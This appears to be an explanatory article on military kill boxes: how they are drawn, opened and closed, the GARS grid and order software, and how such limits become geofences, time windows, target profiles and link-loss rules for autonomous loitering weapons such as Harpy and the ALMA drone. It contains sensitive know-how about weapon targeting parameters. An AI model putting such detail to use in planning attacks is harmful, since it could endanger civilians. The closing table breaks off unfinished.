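# Kill boxes and the command of several autonomous weapon systems in separate zones

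## What a kill box is, and what counts as an autonomous weapon or a swarm

A kill box is a block of ground and airspace in which military forces may attack targets without clearing each strike with other friendly units. American planners developed it for crewed aircraft. It is relevant to autonomous weapons because the people who launch them make similar decisions beforehand about where, for how long and against what the weapons may fire.

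Kill boxes exist because jets, helicopters, drones and artillery shells pass through the same air while soldiers of the same side move about below. A pilot who spots an enemy column may not know that a friendly patrol is in the next village, or that a battery is about to fire through the aircraft's path. Someone has to check for these dangers, which takes time. Under the US Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020), the ground commander decides on air attacks close to friendly troops, known as close air support. The commander usually delegates that power to trained controllers, who clear the aircraft to attack. Air interdiction, the attack of enemy forces farther away, doesn't need this extra clearance because the risk of hitting one's own side is lower.

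Commanders therefore need a way to mark where the stricter procedure ends. They use fire support coordination measures, lines or areas on the map that permit or restrict fire so that units do not endanger one another. One of the most important is the fire support coordination line. On its near side, the land commander approves air strikes in near real time. Beyond it, aircraft have more freedom but still coordinate with the headquarters that their attacks affect.

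A single line across a whole front is a crude way to control attacks, as the 1991 Gulf War showed. *The Doctrinal Morass of Integrating Joint Operations Beyond the Fire Support Coordination*, written by Pumphrey at the Canadian Forces College in 2004, describes how longer-ranged rockets and attack helicopters led armies to move the line from 10 or 20 kilometres ahead of their forward troops to 80. Pumphrey relays a complaint from Charles Horner, the general who commanded the air campaign, that the line at one point lay well north of the Tigris while the Iraqi army was still on the highway south of the river. By Horner's account, aircraft had to follow the rules for close air support, but there were no forward controllers in the area to clear them, and Iraqi units got across. Horner was not a neutral witness, since the air force and the army disagreed over who should control attacks in that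 space, but his account makes clear how a line set too far forward can hinder air attacks. A kill box lets a commander open one area on the near side of the line to attack without moving the line.

### What a kill box permits

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), a manual for all the American services, divides coordination measures into permissive ones, which speed up attacks, and restrictive ones, which protect friendly forces. It lists the kill box as permissive. Commanders normally combine a coordination measure for the ground with an airspace measure for the air above, which makes the box three-dimensional. Participating aircraft may attack surface targets inside it without checking again with the commander who set it up, and without a controller directing the attack. The box is also restrictive, because friendly ground troops and aircraft with no part in the operation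 stay out of it.

Commanders still have to coordinate, but they do it once, in advance, and everyone can see from the box that it has been done. The manual calls a kill box "a measure, not a mission", meaning that drawing one does not commit anyone to attack.

*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) distinguishes blue kill boxes from purple ones. A blue kill box permits attacks from the air, and a purple one also permits indirect fire from the surface, meaning artillery, rockets and other weapons whose crews fire at targets they cannot see directly. The purple kind takes more planning because shells and aircraft share the same airspace. Planners usually separate them by height, with pilots staying above an agreed altitude and gunners choosing trajectories that peak below it. They can also separate them horizontally or by time.

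### What it leaves in place

A kill box coordinates friendly forces and does not affect whether a particular truck is a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a kill box, like several other permissive measures, "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". They also say that attacks must still comply with the law of war and with the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may use its weapons. The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, includes duties to tell military targets from civilian ones and to weigh the civilian harm an attack may cause.

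US Air Force commanders may delegate release authority, the power to decide that a weapon leaves the aircraft, to the crew flying an interdiction mission. The crew must then meet the theatre's identification standards. Greg Defore, an Air Force major quoted in Defense One's *When the Enemy Is Everywhere* (2016), said that in 2003 crews had to identify a target by eye, establish that it was hostile and military, and check it against the nearest friendly positions. He explained that a pilot who was certain a vehicle was not friendly might still hold fire because it could be a farm vehicle or a truck carrying humanitarian food.

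The same article makes a much harsher case against the kill box. It defines the box as a space in which American and allied forces are "completely free to open fire", and argues that in later counterterrorism campaigns the United States combined such boxes with kill lists and with software that flagged people by their pattern of behaviour, so that anyone inside could be classed as a combatant after the fact. The definition misstates doctrine, and the article's example, a phone that has called suspicious numbers, is hypothetical. But the criticism identifies a real problem. Identification by eye worked during the invasion of Iraq because the Iraqi army had recognisable vehicles and positions. Where fighters and civilians look alike, a box drawn on a map does not separate them, so protecting civilians depends on how well the attacker can tell them apart.

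The kill box differs from the free-fire area, though people often confuse the two. Any weapon system may fire into a free-fire area without further coordination with the headquarters that established it. Commanders use free-fire areas to speed up fire and to give aircraft a place to jettison munitions. Usually only a commander with authority over the ground, at division level or higher, may declare one. A kill box is narrower in scope. It is used for interdiction, and a blue kill box may be open only to aircraft. It also includes a block of airspace, restricted to keep participating aircraft clear of friendly shells and to keep other traffic out. The rules of engagement and the law of war apply in full in both areas, despite the name "free-fire".

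A "kill zone" is different from a kill box. In older tactical usage, it is the ground that an ambush covers with fire. Journalists writing about the war in Ukraine use the phrase for the belt along the front where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves. No commander sets the boundaries of that belt, publishes its hours or closes it, and its edges shift with the range and number of the drones.

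### From grid squares to a manual

The kill box is older than the Gulf War. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces it to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany laid grids over the map to control airspace quickly and called the squares kill boxes. They used the squares to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery.

The 1991 war was the method's first large test. Early attacks by F-16s and B-52s on the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had little success, and according to Andrews's *Airpower against an Army*, the American air command responded with six tactical innovations in one week. One was the "killer scout", an F-16 pilot who worked an assigned box, passed target information to arriving aircraft and kept them out of one another's way. A fighter wing had requested this role on 3 February, asking for an aircraft to stay over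 the Iraqi rear, check the targets on the daily list and find new ones.

Accounts differ on how large the kill boxes were in 1991. Neuenswander and colleagues describe squares of 30 minutes of arc, about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) long and slightly narrower. Air & Space Forces Magazine says planners divided 30-mile blocks into kill boxes of 15 miles by 15, and that nine of the larger blocks held the bulk of the Iraqi army. Defense One cites a history of the air campaign that likens the area of one "quadrant" to that of New York City, which fits the smaller square. On either account, a box was the size of a city or a county, and most of the targets in it were a regular army's equipment in open desert.

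At that stage the kill box was mainly a tool for keeping aircraft apart beyond the coordination line. It kept its 30-by-30 form over Kosovo and in the first operations in Afghanistan. In 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, American air planners labelled every square in the theatre a kill box and split each into nine smaller ones of 10 nautical miles a side. Aircraft could use a square for interdiction only when it was "open", and the army then kept its shells and rockets below an agreed altitude. At other times crews used the squares for anything, including air-to-air refuelling, so a term that had meant permission to attack became a way to describe a location.

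After the invasion, officers from the different services set out to undo that. They recommended that the kill box become a coordination measure in its own right, that crews enter one only to attack, and that a separate grid replace kill boxes as the common reference system. Some thought the name too barbaric for official use, but the working groups kept it. The first multi-service manual, written in 2004 and published in June 2005, adopted the main recommendations and introduced blue and purple boxes.

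Later editions moved the boxes onto the Global Area Reference System, a worldwide grid that names areas by cells, quadrants and keypads. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022) is on restricted distribution. It was issued that October after a test of whether the services' computers could pass a kill box to one another, and its public description presents it as a single source for planning and controlling operations in kill boxes. Other doctrine also still includes kill boxes. The US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-03, Counterland Operations* lists clearer rules for interdiction in a kill box on the near side of the coordination line as one of the changes in a later revision.

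### Autonomous weapons, target profiles and swarms

Throughout this history, a person selected the targets in the box, either from a cockpit or through a drone's camera. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A missile that steers itself towards a tank a soldier has picked out does not meet this definition, however sophisticated its guidance, because the soldier selected the target. The Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there until it detects a radar of the right kind and dives on it.

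*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) surveyed what armed forces had already fielded. Most of the weapons that could find and engage targets by themselves were defensive, and their crews relied on that ability only when an attack left too little time for a human response. Loitering weapons, such as the Harpy, were the only offensive type then known to have this ability. Their users decide in advance how long they may loiter, over what area, and what category of target they may attack. A kill box also sets a time and an area, but it leaves the crew to judge what category of target to attack.

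A weapon's target profile is the set of sensed features that it treats as marking a target. For the Harpy, it is a pattern of radar emissions. For a weapon that hunts armour, it might be a hot engine in a metal hull of a certain size and shape. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that the performance of target-recognition software dropped quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but a weapon that uses it still only matches what it senses to a list of features. Defore's farm vehicle shows the limits of this matching. A pilot can hold fire on a tractor because of what it probably is and what it is doing there. A weapon whose profile also fits a large tractor will attack it even when working as designed.

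How much this matters depends on how much control people have over each attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A sentry gun, for example, detects and tracks someone approaching but fires only when its operator gives the order. With a human on the loop, attacks proceed unless a person stops them. Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, can work this way, with the crew watching and able to halt it. If a loitering weapon has lost its radio link, or never had one, its users can neither approve nor stop its attacks after launch.

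A swarm is a set of uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another and are commanded as a group. For example, twenty small drones ordered to search a valley might divide the ground among themselves and, when one crashes, spread out to cover the gap without new instructions from the operator. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm in this sense, even if they arrive together. Swarming and autonomous attack are separate properties. A swarm may carry only cameras, or may pass every target to a person for approval, and an autonomous weapon may fly alone. Boulanin and Verbruggen nonetheless urged diplomats to consider swarming alongside targeting in the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

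Commanders could stop clearing each strike in a kill box because a trained crew would still look at each target and could decline to attack it. An autonomous weapon in the same box has a target profile instead of a crew, and a swarm may put dozens of such weapons there under a single operator. Forces usually open more than one box at a time. The unresolved question is what happens to human control when machines that choose their own targets operate in several boxes, in different places, at once.

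## How a kill box is drawn, opened, tracked and closed

Commanders create and end a kill box by order. While it exists, staff at several headquarters need the same information about whether it is open. In an invented example, an army corps, a formation of several divisions, holds a line at about 48 degrees north. Its intelligence staff expect enemy supply trucks to gather in a forest 25 kilometres ahead, within range of the corps's artillery and on the near side of the fire support coordination line. The corps commander wants aircraft to attack the trucks as they arrive, without asking the corps to approve each strike.

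### Who proposes the box and who approves it

The process starts when the corps nominates the trucks as a target to the air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs air operations for the whole joint force. Staff there rank the nomination against those from other formations and decide whether to assign aircraft to it. According to the US Air Force, planners assign the aircraft first and then set up the kill box with the land or maritime commander concerned and the staff who manage the airspace.

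The "supported" commander, the one the other forces are helping, formally establishes the box. In the corps's own area this is normally the land commander, who sets target priorities and the timing of attacks there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require this commander to consult superior, subordinate, supporting and affected commanders, but let designated staff approve the box. Most of the work is consultation, because everyone consulted gives something up. The artillery may have to limit how high it fires, ground units have to stay out of the forest, and pilots on other missions have to fly around it.

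Staff also check the plan against two lists, one of places that forces may not attack and one of targets that they may attack only under restrictions. They then draw matching protective measures on the map. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that failing to do this may lead to civilian deaths or injuries. If there is a clinic at the edge of the forest, for example, staff can put a no-fire area around it inside the kill box. Protective measures inside a box always take priority over the box's general permission to attack. A no-fire area has two exceptions. The headquarters that set it up may approve a particular mission, and a commander whose troops come under fire from inside it may respond with the minimum force needed to defend them.

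### Naming the ground

A kill box can have almost any outline. Neuenswander and colleagues list four ways to draw one: take the boundary from a standard grid, follow clear terrain features, list coordinates, or give a radius around a central point. Planners normally use the grid because a grid square is quicker to read out over a radio and has the same name on every map, although a terrain feature such as a river is easy to recognise from a cockpit.

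The preferred grid is the Global Area Reference System (GARS), whose development the US Secretary of Defense ordered in 2006. It divides the globe into 259,200 cells, in 720 columns and 360 rows. Each cell measures 30 by 30 minutes of arc (60 minutes make one degree). A cell's code has three digits for the column, counted eastwards from the 180th meridian, then two letters for the row, counted northwards from the South Pole. A further digit from 1 to 4 identifies a quadrant of 15 by 15 minutes within the cell, and a last digit from 1 to 9 identifies a "keypad" of 5 by 5 minutes within the quadrant, numbered in the same layout as a telephone's keys.

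NGA, the US government's mapping and imagery agency, illustrates the system with the code 006AG39, which identifies a small area of Antarctica. Column 006 runs from 177.5 to 177 degrees west, and row AG from 87 to 86.5 degrees south. Quadrant 3 is the south-western quarter of the cell where they meet, and keypad 9 is the south-eastern ninth of that quadrant.

A keypad measures about 9.3 kilometres from north to south at any latitude. It is about as wide at the equator, but its width shrinks towards the poles in proportion to the cosine of the latitude, because the lines of longitude converge. At 48 degrees north, a keypad is about 6.2 kilometres wide and covers roughly 57 square kilometres, slightly less than Manhattan.

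| Unit | Minutes of arc | North–south by east–west at 48° N | Area at 48° N | Area at the equator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypad | 5 × 5 | 9.3 × 6.2 km | 57 km² | 86 km² |
| Quadrant | 15 × 15 | 27.8 × 18.6 km | 516 km² | 772 km² |
| Cell | 30 × 30 | 55.6 × 37.2 km | 2,070 km² | 3,090 km² |

The figure for a cell's area at the equator matches the 900 square nautical miles given in Civil Air Patrol's *Global Area Reference System*, an introduction for volunteer search crews.

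After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, officers asked for divisions smaller than the 10-nautical-mile squares they had used there. A keypad at the equator has a quarter of the area of those squares, and one at 48 degrees north is still big enough to hold several villages. Its edges follow the grid rather than the terrain. If the forest lies across the line between two keypads, the corps can name both and open about 115 square kilometres to attack. It can also list coordinates that follow the edge of the trees, but this takes longer and gives staff more figures to mistype.

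A GARS code identifies an area, so it cannot give a pilot the position of a truck. Ground units use the Military Grid Reference System for exact positions. GARS also does not include height, so planners have to add vertical limits themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3900.01C*, a 2007 instruction that has since lapsed, described GARS as a two-dimensional starting point for control measures.

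### Height, time and the shells overhead

The corps needs a blue box if only aircraft will attack the trucks, and a purple one if it also wants to use its artillery. For a purple box, *JP 3-52*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on airspace control, calls for "appropriate restrictions". Public doctrine leaves the choice of restrictions to the planners, who can separate aircraft and shells by height, time or lateral distance.

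If aircraft stay above a set altitude, perhaps 15,000 feet, and artillery fire stays below it, both can attack at the same time. But pilots then have to look for trucks from higher up, possibly through cloud, and gunners can't use their steepest trajectories or some of their long-range rockets.

Separation by time removes the height limits, but the artillery and aircraft must take turns. The guns might fire for ten minutes and then stop while aircraft enter. This fails if anyone is working from the wrong schedule. With lateral separation, the artillery could attack targets in the forest north of a road while aircraft attack those to the south. Trucks that cross the road then become the other attacker's targets.

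The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe these three methods for airspace coordination areas, which are blocks or corridors of air where aircraft are reasonably safe from friendly shells. A formal area has a minimum and maximum altitude, a baseline with coordinates at each end, a width and effective times. Units more often use informal areas, which a battalion can approve when time is short. Staff don't normally mark these on maps, so informal areas protect only the crews who have heard about them.

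Neuenswander and colleagues report that American forces in Korea adapted the joint fires area, an alternative to the kill box, into several layers stacked above the same ground. Each layer's colour stood for a band of altitude. In the kill box manual, blue and purple stand for the kinds of weapon that may attack, so a liaison officer who moved between the two systems would have had to relearn what the colours meant.

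### Publication and opening

The corps's box now has an outline, vertical limits, a type, a start time and an end time. It takes effect across the force through the airspace control order, which lists for all units the airspace measures in force, with their locations and times. The US Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* explains that the airspace control authority, the commander responsible for the airspace over the whole operation, publishes this order. A separate document, the air tasking order, assigns particular aircraft to enter the box and attack.

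An entry in the order is short. The Army Study Guide's *Airspace Control Order* gives an old US Army format with lines for the type of airspace, its name or number, its start and end times, and one action, "establish" or "cancel". Planners now send the order as a structured data message that other headquarters' computers can read, and units pass on the same information by voice. The exact way to enter a kill box in the order is not public.

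According to Fillman and DeFore, staff in large operations have updated the order up to 12 times a day, or once every two hours on average. Trucks can arrive, unload and leave in that time. The restricted manual from the Air Land Sea Application Center includes options for targets that leave no time for an update. Fillman and DeFore, who wrote for that centre, treat these options as exceptions. They argue that it will be very hard to make sure everyone involved knows about a box that is missing from the order.

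A kill box can be listed in the order without being open. If opening it also limits how high artillery can fire, as it did in Iraq in 2003, pilots cannot safely attack until every battery knows about the limit.

Local procedure determines how many people must agree before a box opens. In Iraq the US Marines drew an extra line about 18.6 kilometres ahead of their troops, roughly the range of their artillery, and beyond it they could open kill boxes more easily. According to the defence analyst Rebecca Grant, whose account the US Air Force reprints in its doctrine, every level of command listened in on requests for air strikes there and intervened only to stop a request. The method was fast, and pilots soon learned that the Marines' air support centre could find them targets quickly. But silence counted as consent, so an officer who missed a message was taken to have agreed with it.

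### Working inside the box

Pilots on their way to the corps's box do not need fresh permission from the corps, but they check in by radio. On the near side of the fire support coordination line, they call the air support operations center, a unit that works alongside the army and controls the aircraft over it. Its controllers update them on possible targets, anti-aircraft threats and the positions of friendly troops. Beyond the line, a radar aircraft or a ground radar station usually takes over. The call gives controllers a last chance to tell a crew about any changes since it read the order.

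Since 2009 the manual has also provided for a kill box coordinator, which Fillman and DeFore describe as one of that edition's main changes, along with the move to GARS. Published articles name the coordinator but don't list the duties, which are in the restricted manual. They are probably much like those of the killer scouts' successors, who fly what the US Air Force calls strike coordination and reconnaissance. On these missions, one aircraft searches a box or grid square and finds targets for others. In the case of the corps in 1991, a coordinator would have kept track of which aircraft were over the forest and which trucks they had already hit, and brought in the next pair when the air was clear.

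### Closing and cancelling

The corps may want to end the attacks early because the trucks have gone or its own troops are about to advance into the forest. It can close the box, which stops attacks but lets them resume later, or cancel the box, which removes it from the order. If the corps does neither, the box lapses at its published end time.

Opening or closing a kill box follows the procedure the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out for any change to a fire support coordination measure. The operations staff tell the other headquarters what will change and when. Once the commander orders the change, they check with every liaison officer that it has gone out. This check matters most when a box closes, because a pilot who hasn't heard may bomb troops who have just moved in, whereas one who hasn't heard that a box is about to open only loses some time.

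A purple box also has to close in the right sequence. Aircraft should leave before the artillery stops observing its height limit, and both should stop attacking before ground units enter. A battery that receives the message early and acts on it at once could fire through airspace that aircraft are still using. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend sending out a series of future fire support coordination lines in advance, so that a short message can activate the next one. Staff could also prepare kill boxes in advance to shorten the messages, but they would still have to confirm that each message had arrived.

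### The missing code

These steps depend on the services' computers being able to pass a kill box to one another. The officers who wrote the first manual, published in 2005, assumed that the software would adopt their new terms. Fillman and DeFore report that nobody recognised this mistake until 2020.

The fault lay in the Theater Battle Management Core System, the program that air operations centres used to write their orders in a standard message format with a fixed list of codes. In 2005 the agency in charge of the format added a kill box code to the 2006 version. It lengthened an outdated code, KILLB, to KILLBX, because six characters was the safe limit. But the agency could not make anyone install the new version. In 2007 the US Air Force decided to replace the whole program and cut its funding to basic upkeep, so the program stayed on the 2004 version of the format. That version reflected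 doctrine as of 2003, before the kill box became a formal coordination measure. The replacement had still not arrived in early 2022.

The officers who revised the manual in 2008 declined to adopt the joint fires area in full because it depended on a program that did not yet exist, and they did not want to base procedures on something untested. Later editions still came out without a trial on the computers already in service, and units in the field used local workarounds.

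Official documents had long been inconsistent about which measures governed fire and which governed airspace. Roberts, Shafer and Pope (2022), in *Coordination Measures*, found that one joint manual classed certain measures as fire support measures, while another manual and the message format classed them as airspace measures. They also describe an attempt to fix this in 2010, when a working group cut 168 listed uses of such measures to 97. Ten years later, the army's and air force's doctrine centres asked which type of restricted airspace planners should use for the upper part of a kill box, since the choice would affect how artillery computers responded. The review that followed found that the KILLBX code was not available in the software that produced the order, and that staff could not carry out many of the instructions in the 2014 and 2018 manuals on their digital systems. Fillman and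 DeFore call those instructions "doctrinally correct, but tactically incorrect".

### The 2021 test

The Air Land Sea Application Center ran a test to find a workable method, looking only at how the airspace control order is sent and processed. The testers devised a standard way to describe a kill box using only the codes in the 2004 format, and in December 2021 they tried it live on 16 systems and software tools.

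| Used by | Systems in the test |
|---|---|
| Air Force | Theater Battle Management Core System, with five planning and monitoring tools; a prototype airspace management application |
| Army | Tactical Airspace Integration System; Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System; Air and Missile Defense Workstation |
| Marine Corps | Theater Battle Management Core System; Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System; Common Aviation Command and Control System |
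| Navy | The same three as the Marine Corps; Joint Mission Planning System; E-2C Hawkeye radar aircraft |
| All services | Joint Automated Deep Operations Coordination System; Global Command and Control System; FalconView mapping software |

The workaround let the systems send and process a kill box, and the artillery system responded correctly to each part of it. This was important for safety, because gunners rely on that system when they plan their fire. The old format also had an advantage, since every service could still read it because none had been able to stop using it.

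Fillman and DeFore call the result "the best set of tradeoffs", but they do not report error rates or how long messages took to arrive. They were also writing for the organisation that ran the test and publishes the manual. Still, they are frank about its past mistakes, and they conclude that any digital link people have assumed but not tested is a risk to the force. The 2022 manual adopted their two main recommendations, that a kill box should appear in the airspace control order or an update to it, and that everyone should enter it there in the standard way.

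The test also confirmed that, under the new standard, staff still had to track the status of each kill box by hand, for both fire and airspace, at every level of the system that links air and ground forces. The order shows when a box is due to be in force, but not whether the corps has since closed it or the guns have paused to let aircraft in. Someone at each headquarters has to hear of each change, record it and pass it on.

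The work of keeping records consistent grows with the number of boxes. If six headquarters track the same box, they have six entries to keep in agreement. With ten boxes they have sixty, and each opening or closing requires six updates, any of which someone may make late or forget. A pilot with an outdated entry may still learn the box's current status when checking in by radio, but a machine working from stored boundaries may lack that safeguard.

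### The software since then

The US Air Force has begun to replace the old program with KRADOS, a cloud-based set of applications. In May 2021 the air operations centre responsible for the Middle East became the first to plan its attacks with KRADOS, according to Volpe's *609th AOC optimizes ATO production, first to use KRADOS operationally*. The centre switched over fully on 20 November 2022. AFCENT, the air command it serves, said this was the first time the centre had built and flown its tasking and airspace orders without the old program.

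Other air operations centres are adopting KRADOS more slowly. *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, February 2026) counts 21 centres and reports that KRADOS has started to reach them. It also describes plans for a later generation of software that would use artificial intelligence to speed up decisions, with a contract due in June 2027. None of these accounts mentions the kill box code, or whether the new software can track a box's status without someone typing it in.

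## Turning a kill box into limits on an autonomous weapon

Suppose the corps commander sends loitering weapons instead of aircraft against the trucks in the forest. Pilots can read a kill box order and ask a controller about it, but these weapons need their limits stored as data before launch. The main limits are a geofence, a time window, a target profile, a cap on attacks, and a rule for what the weapon does when its radio link fails or its time runs out.

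Operators of some missiles already enter settings like these. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that published Boulanin and Verbruggen's survey, gives the example of Norway's Naval Strike Missile. Its operators set the zones where it may fly and attack, its altitude, its minimum flight time and its direction of approach. They can change these settings to suit different rules of engagement.

### What each setting controls

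A geofence is a boundary in the weapon's software that the onboard computer keeps comparing with the weapon's estimated position. Designers can apply the boundary to flight, so that the weapon turns back at the edge, or to attack, so that it may cross the edge but not strike anything beyond it. For the forest, staff could enter the corners of the keypad, add a ceiling, and exclude the clinic from the permitted area. This exclusion would be stricter than the no-fire area it copies, because a commander under fire from the clinic could not waive it once the weapon was out of contact.

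The geofence controls where attacks happen only as accurately as the weapon can locate itself and its target. Satellite navigation can drift, an enemy can jam it, and a camera can only estimate the distance to a truck. Even a perfect geofence doesn't help the weapon identify which vehicles inside it belong to the enemy.

The time window sets when attacks may begin and when they must stop. The corps can close an ordinary kill box early, but a weapon with no link can keep attacking until its stored end time. If the corps wants to advance at 07:30 and the window runs to 08:00, its troops have to wait half an hour or risk attack by their own side's weapons. With a short window, the commander's information about the area is also still fairly recent when the weapon strikes, though a bus can drive in ten minutes after launch.

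In a kill box the pilot identifies targets, but an autonomous weapon relies on a target profile that staff have to settle before launch. Some targets are harder to profile than others. According to SIPRI, the British Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reportedly uses radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. The corps is looking for supply trucks, which may have the same chassis as civilian trucks. Even an accurate profile does not identify who is driving a truck or standing next to it.

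A cap on attacks limits the total damage. For a weapon that destroys itself when it strikes, the cap is the number of weapons launched. A drone that drops bombs has to count its attacks. If ten drones share a cap of five attacks, they need a working link to keep a shared count. Attacks on the wrong target also count toward the cap, so a drone with a cap of two may hit two tractors by mistake and then stop.

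### When the link fails or time runs out

Someone also has to decide in advance what a weapon should do when it loses contact. According to SIPRI, Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, reportedly shuts down if it is on an uncrewed vehicle and the link to the operator fails. This rule keeps the weapon from firing when nobody can stop it, but it also lets the enemy switch off the vehicle's protection by jamming the radio.

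The Hornet, a drone that Ukrainian units use against Russian convoys, follows the opposite rule. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, explains in *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a France 24 report published by Modern Ghana, that the drone can recognise a truck or armoured vehicle and select it as a target without a connection to the pilot. According to the article, this is useful far from the front line, where a pilot can't count on a radio signal. Nine of the 13 strike videos its journalists examined showed attacks more than 80 kilometres from the front.

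A rule between these two might have the weapon circle for five minutes while it tries to reconnect, or fly back to where it last had a signal, and stop attacking in the meantime. Staff have to choose a rule with jamming in mind, because the link is most likely to fail where the enemy is strongest.

The weapon has to come down when the time window ends or its fuel runs out. SIPRI reports that most loitering weapons destroy themselves if they find no target, while some larger ones can return to base. Self-destruction prevents a late attack, but staff still have to consider what is beneath the weapon when it explodes, and what happens if the fuse fails and leaves a live warhead on the ground.

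### Harpy

Harpy has worked within limits of this kind for decades. Its crew programs a route to the search area or a set of coordinates for it. On arrival, the weapon switches on its seeker and searches first for the radar types at the top of its list. If it finds none, it moves on to secondary targets. The Harpy NG, a later version, can store several such plans and stay in the air for nine hours, according to SIPRI.

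Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) calls the Harpy "fully autonomous and independent" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), and advertises on its website that crews can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is. This is useful against air defences, whose crews move their radars and switch them off to hide. But the people who launch a Harpy choose an area and a kind of signal, and learn only afterwards, if at all, which radar it attacked. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the core problem with autonomous weapons in general: something in the surroundings triggers the attack, so the user does not know the specific target, time or place.

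Armed forces have accepted this for Harpy largely because its profile is unusually good: few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air defence radar. But the profile can't show whether the enemy has parked the radar beside a block of flats, or whether friendly troops have captured it and turned it on. A town's streets can also fill and empty again within nine hours, so a judgement about nearby civilians that was sound at launch may be wrong by the time of the attack.

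The newer Israeli weapons can operate autonomously or with a person in the loop. SIPRI found in 2017 that users seemed to reserve the autonomous mode for attacks on air defences and preferred to keep a person in the loop against targets such as armoured vehicles, which the weapon finds by camera and heat sensor. LOCAAS, an American autonomous loitering weapon, never got past development, partly because the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

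### The ALMA test in Sweden

In January 2026, a small drone called ALMA, with software from the Swedish company Scaleout, did with vehicles what Harpy does with radars. This was at a three-day demonstration that the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors held in Karlskoga, Sweden, with about 20 start-ups and technology firms.

InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar article, describes a drone flight in which people defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but never took over, and the radio link stayed live throughout. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive on it. According to the headline of the original article, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own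 target and struck it* (2026), the drone relied on a map drawn by a human, so a person still set the boundary.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software selects targets. A small onboard computer checks about 30 camera images a second for the types of object the software was trained to recognise, which in the test were a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. The software estimates an object's distance by comparing its apparent size with the real dimensions of its type. The error from a single image was between 0.5% and 5%. If those percentages refer to distance, the estimated position of an object a kilometre away could be off by up to 50 metres, enough to put it on the wrong side of a geofence. Averaging over many images reduced the error to one or two metres.

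The software then scores every detected object with a weighted formula, and the object with the highest score becomes the target. People can set the formula's criteria for each mission. If a higher-scoring object comes into view, the drone can switch to it without human approval. When the target disappears behind cover, the drone flies to the target's last known position, keeps searching, and resumes the attack once it detects the target again with enough confidence. Scaleout does not describe any check that the vehicle the drone finds is the one it lost.

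The published accounts are not fully consistent. Scaleout names the airframe as the Airolit S1, although its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, calls the event the "ALMA Demo". Scaleout's three target types don't include an engineering vehicle, though one may have stood in for a launcher or a radar. The company writes of a "strike demonstration" without describing a hit, and InternetUA reports that BAE's press release didn't mention the strike. Scaleout also places the event "deep in the Swedish arctic", but Karlskoga is at about the latitude of Stockholm. None of this suggests that the strike didn't happen, but there is little public record of it, and most of that comes from a company with a product to sell.

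Even a complete record of one flight would be little evidence of how often the software makes mistakes. To be 95% confident that it wrongly matches fewer than one civilian vehicle in 200, testers would need to show it about 600 such vehicles, in varied conditions, without an error. Neither account mentions any civilian vehicles on the range. Because the drone had a live link, the test did not show how it would behave if it lost contact partway through an attack. The test used only one drone, and Scaleout describes coordination between several as the "logical next step".

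### An illustrative calculation

The figure of one in 200, or 0.5%, helps show how small error rates add up. The calculation below is illustrative and uses assumed inputs, not measurements of any real weapon.

A keypad at 48 degrees north covers about 57 square kilometres. Suppose it contains 57 civilian vehicles, one per square kilometre, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly matching the weapons' target profile. Suppose also that the weapons in the keypad examine every vehicle once, attack every match, and have enough munitions to do so. The expected number of errors is 57 × 0.005, or about 0.29. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁵⁷, or about 25%.

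Ten such zones contain 570 vehicles. The expected number of errors rises to about 2.9, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.995⁵⁷⁰, or about 94%. A commander who would accept the risk in any one zone might well refuse it for all ten, but if each zone were approved separately, none of the approvals would include the combined figure.

A smaller zone lowers the chance of at least one error because the weapons examine fewer vehicles. By the same arithmetic, if staff open only a quarter of the keypad, with 14 vehicles in it, the chance falls to about 7%. If they divide the keypad into four and open all four parts, the weapons examine the same 57 vehicles and the chance is 25% again. Over a longer window, traffic might carry 171 different vehicles through the keypad, which would raise the chance to about 58%.

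### The same software in every zone

All these figures rest on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one vehicle doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. That is a poor assumption for weapons that run identical software, because software that mistakes a snow-covered delivery van for a missile launcher will probably do so wherever there are snow-covered vans.

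Suppose instead that the software makes no errors in ordinary weather but wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in ten after fresh snow, and that fresh snow covers all ten zones in one operation out of 20. The average error rate is still 0.5%, but the errors now occur only in the snowy operations, when they can occur in all ten zones.

| | One zone, 57 vehicles | Ten zones, 570 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
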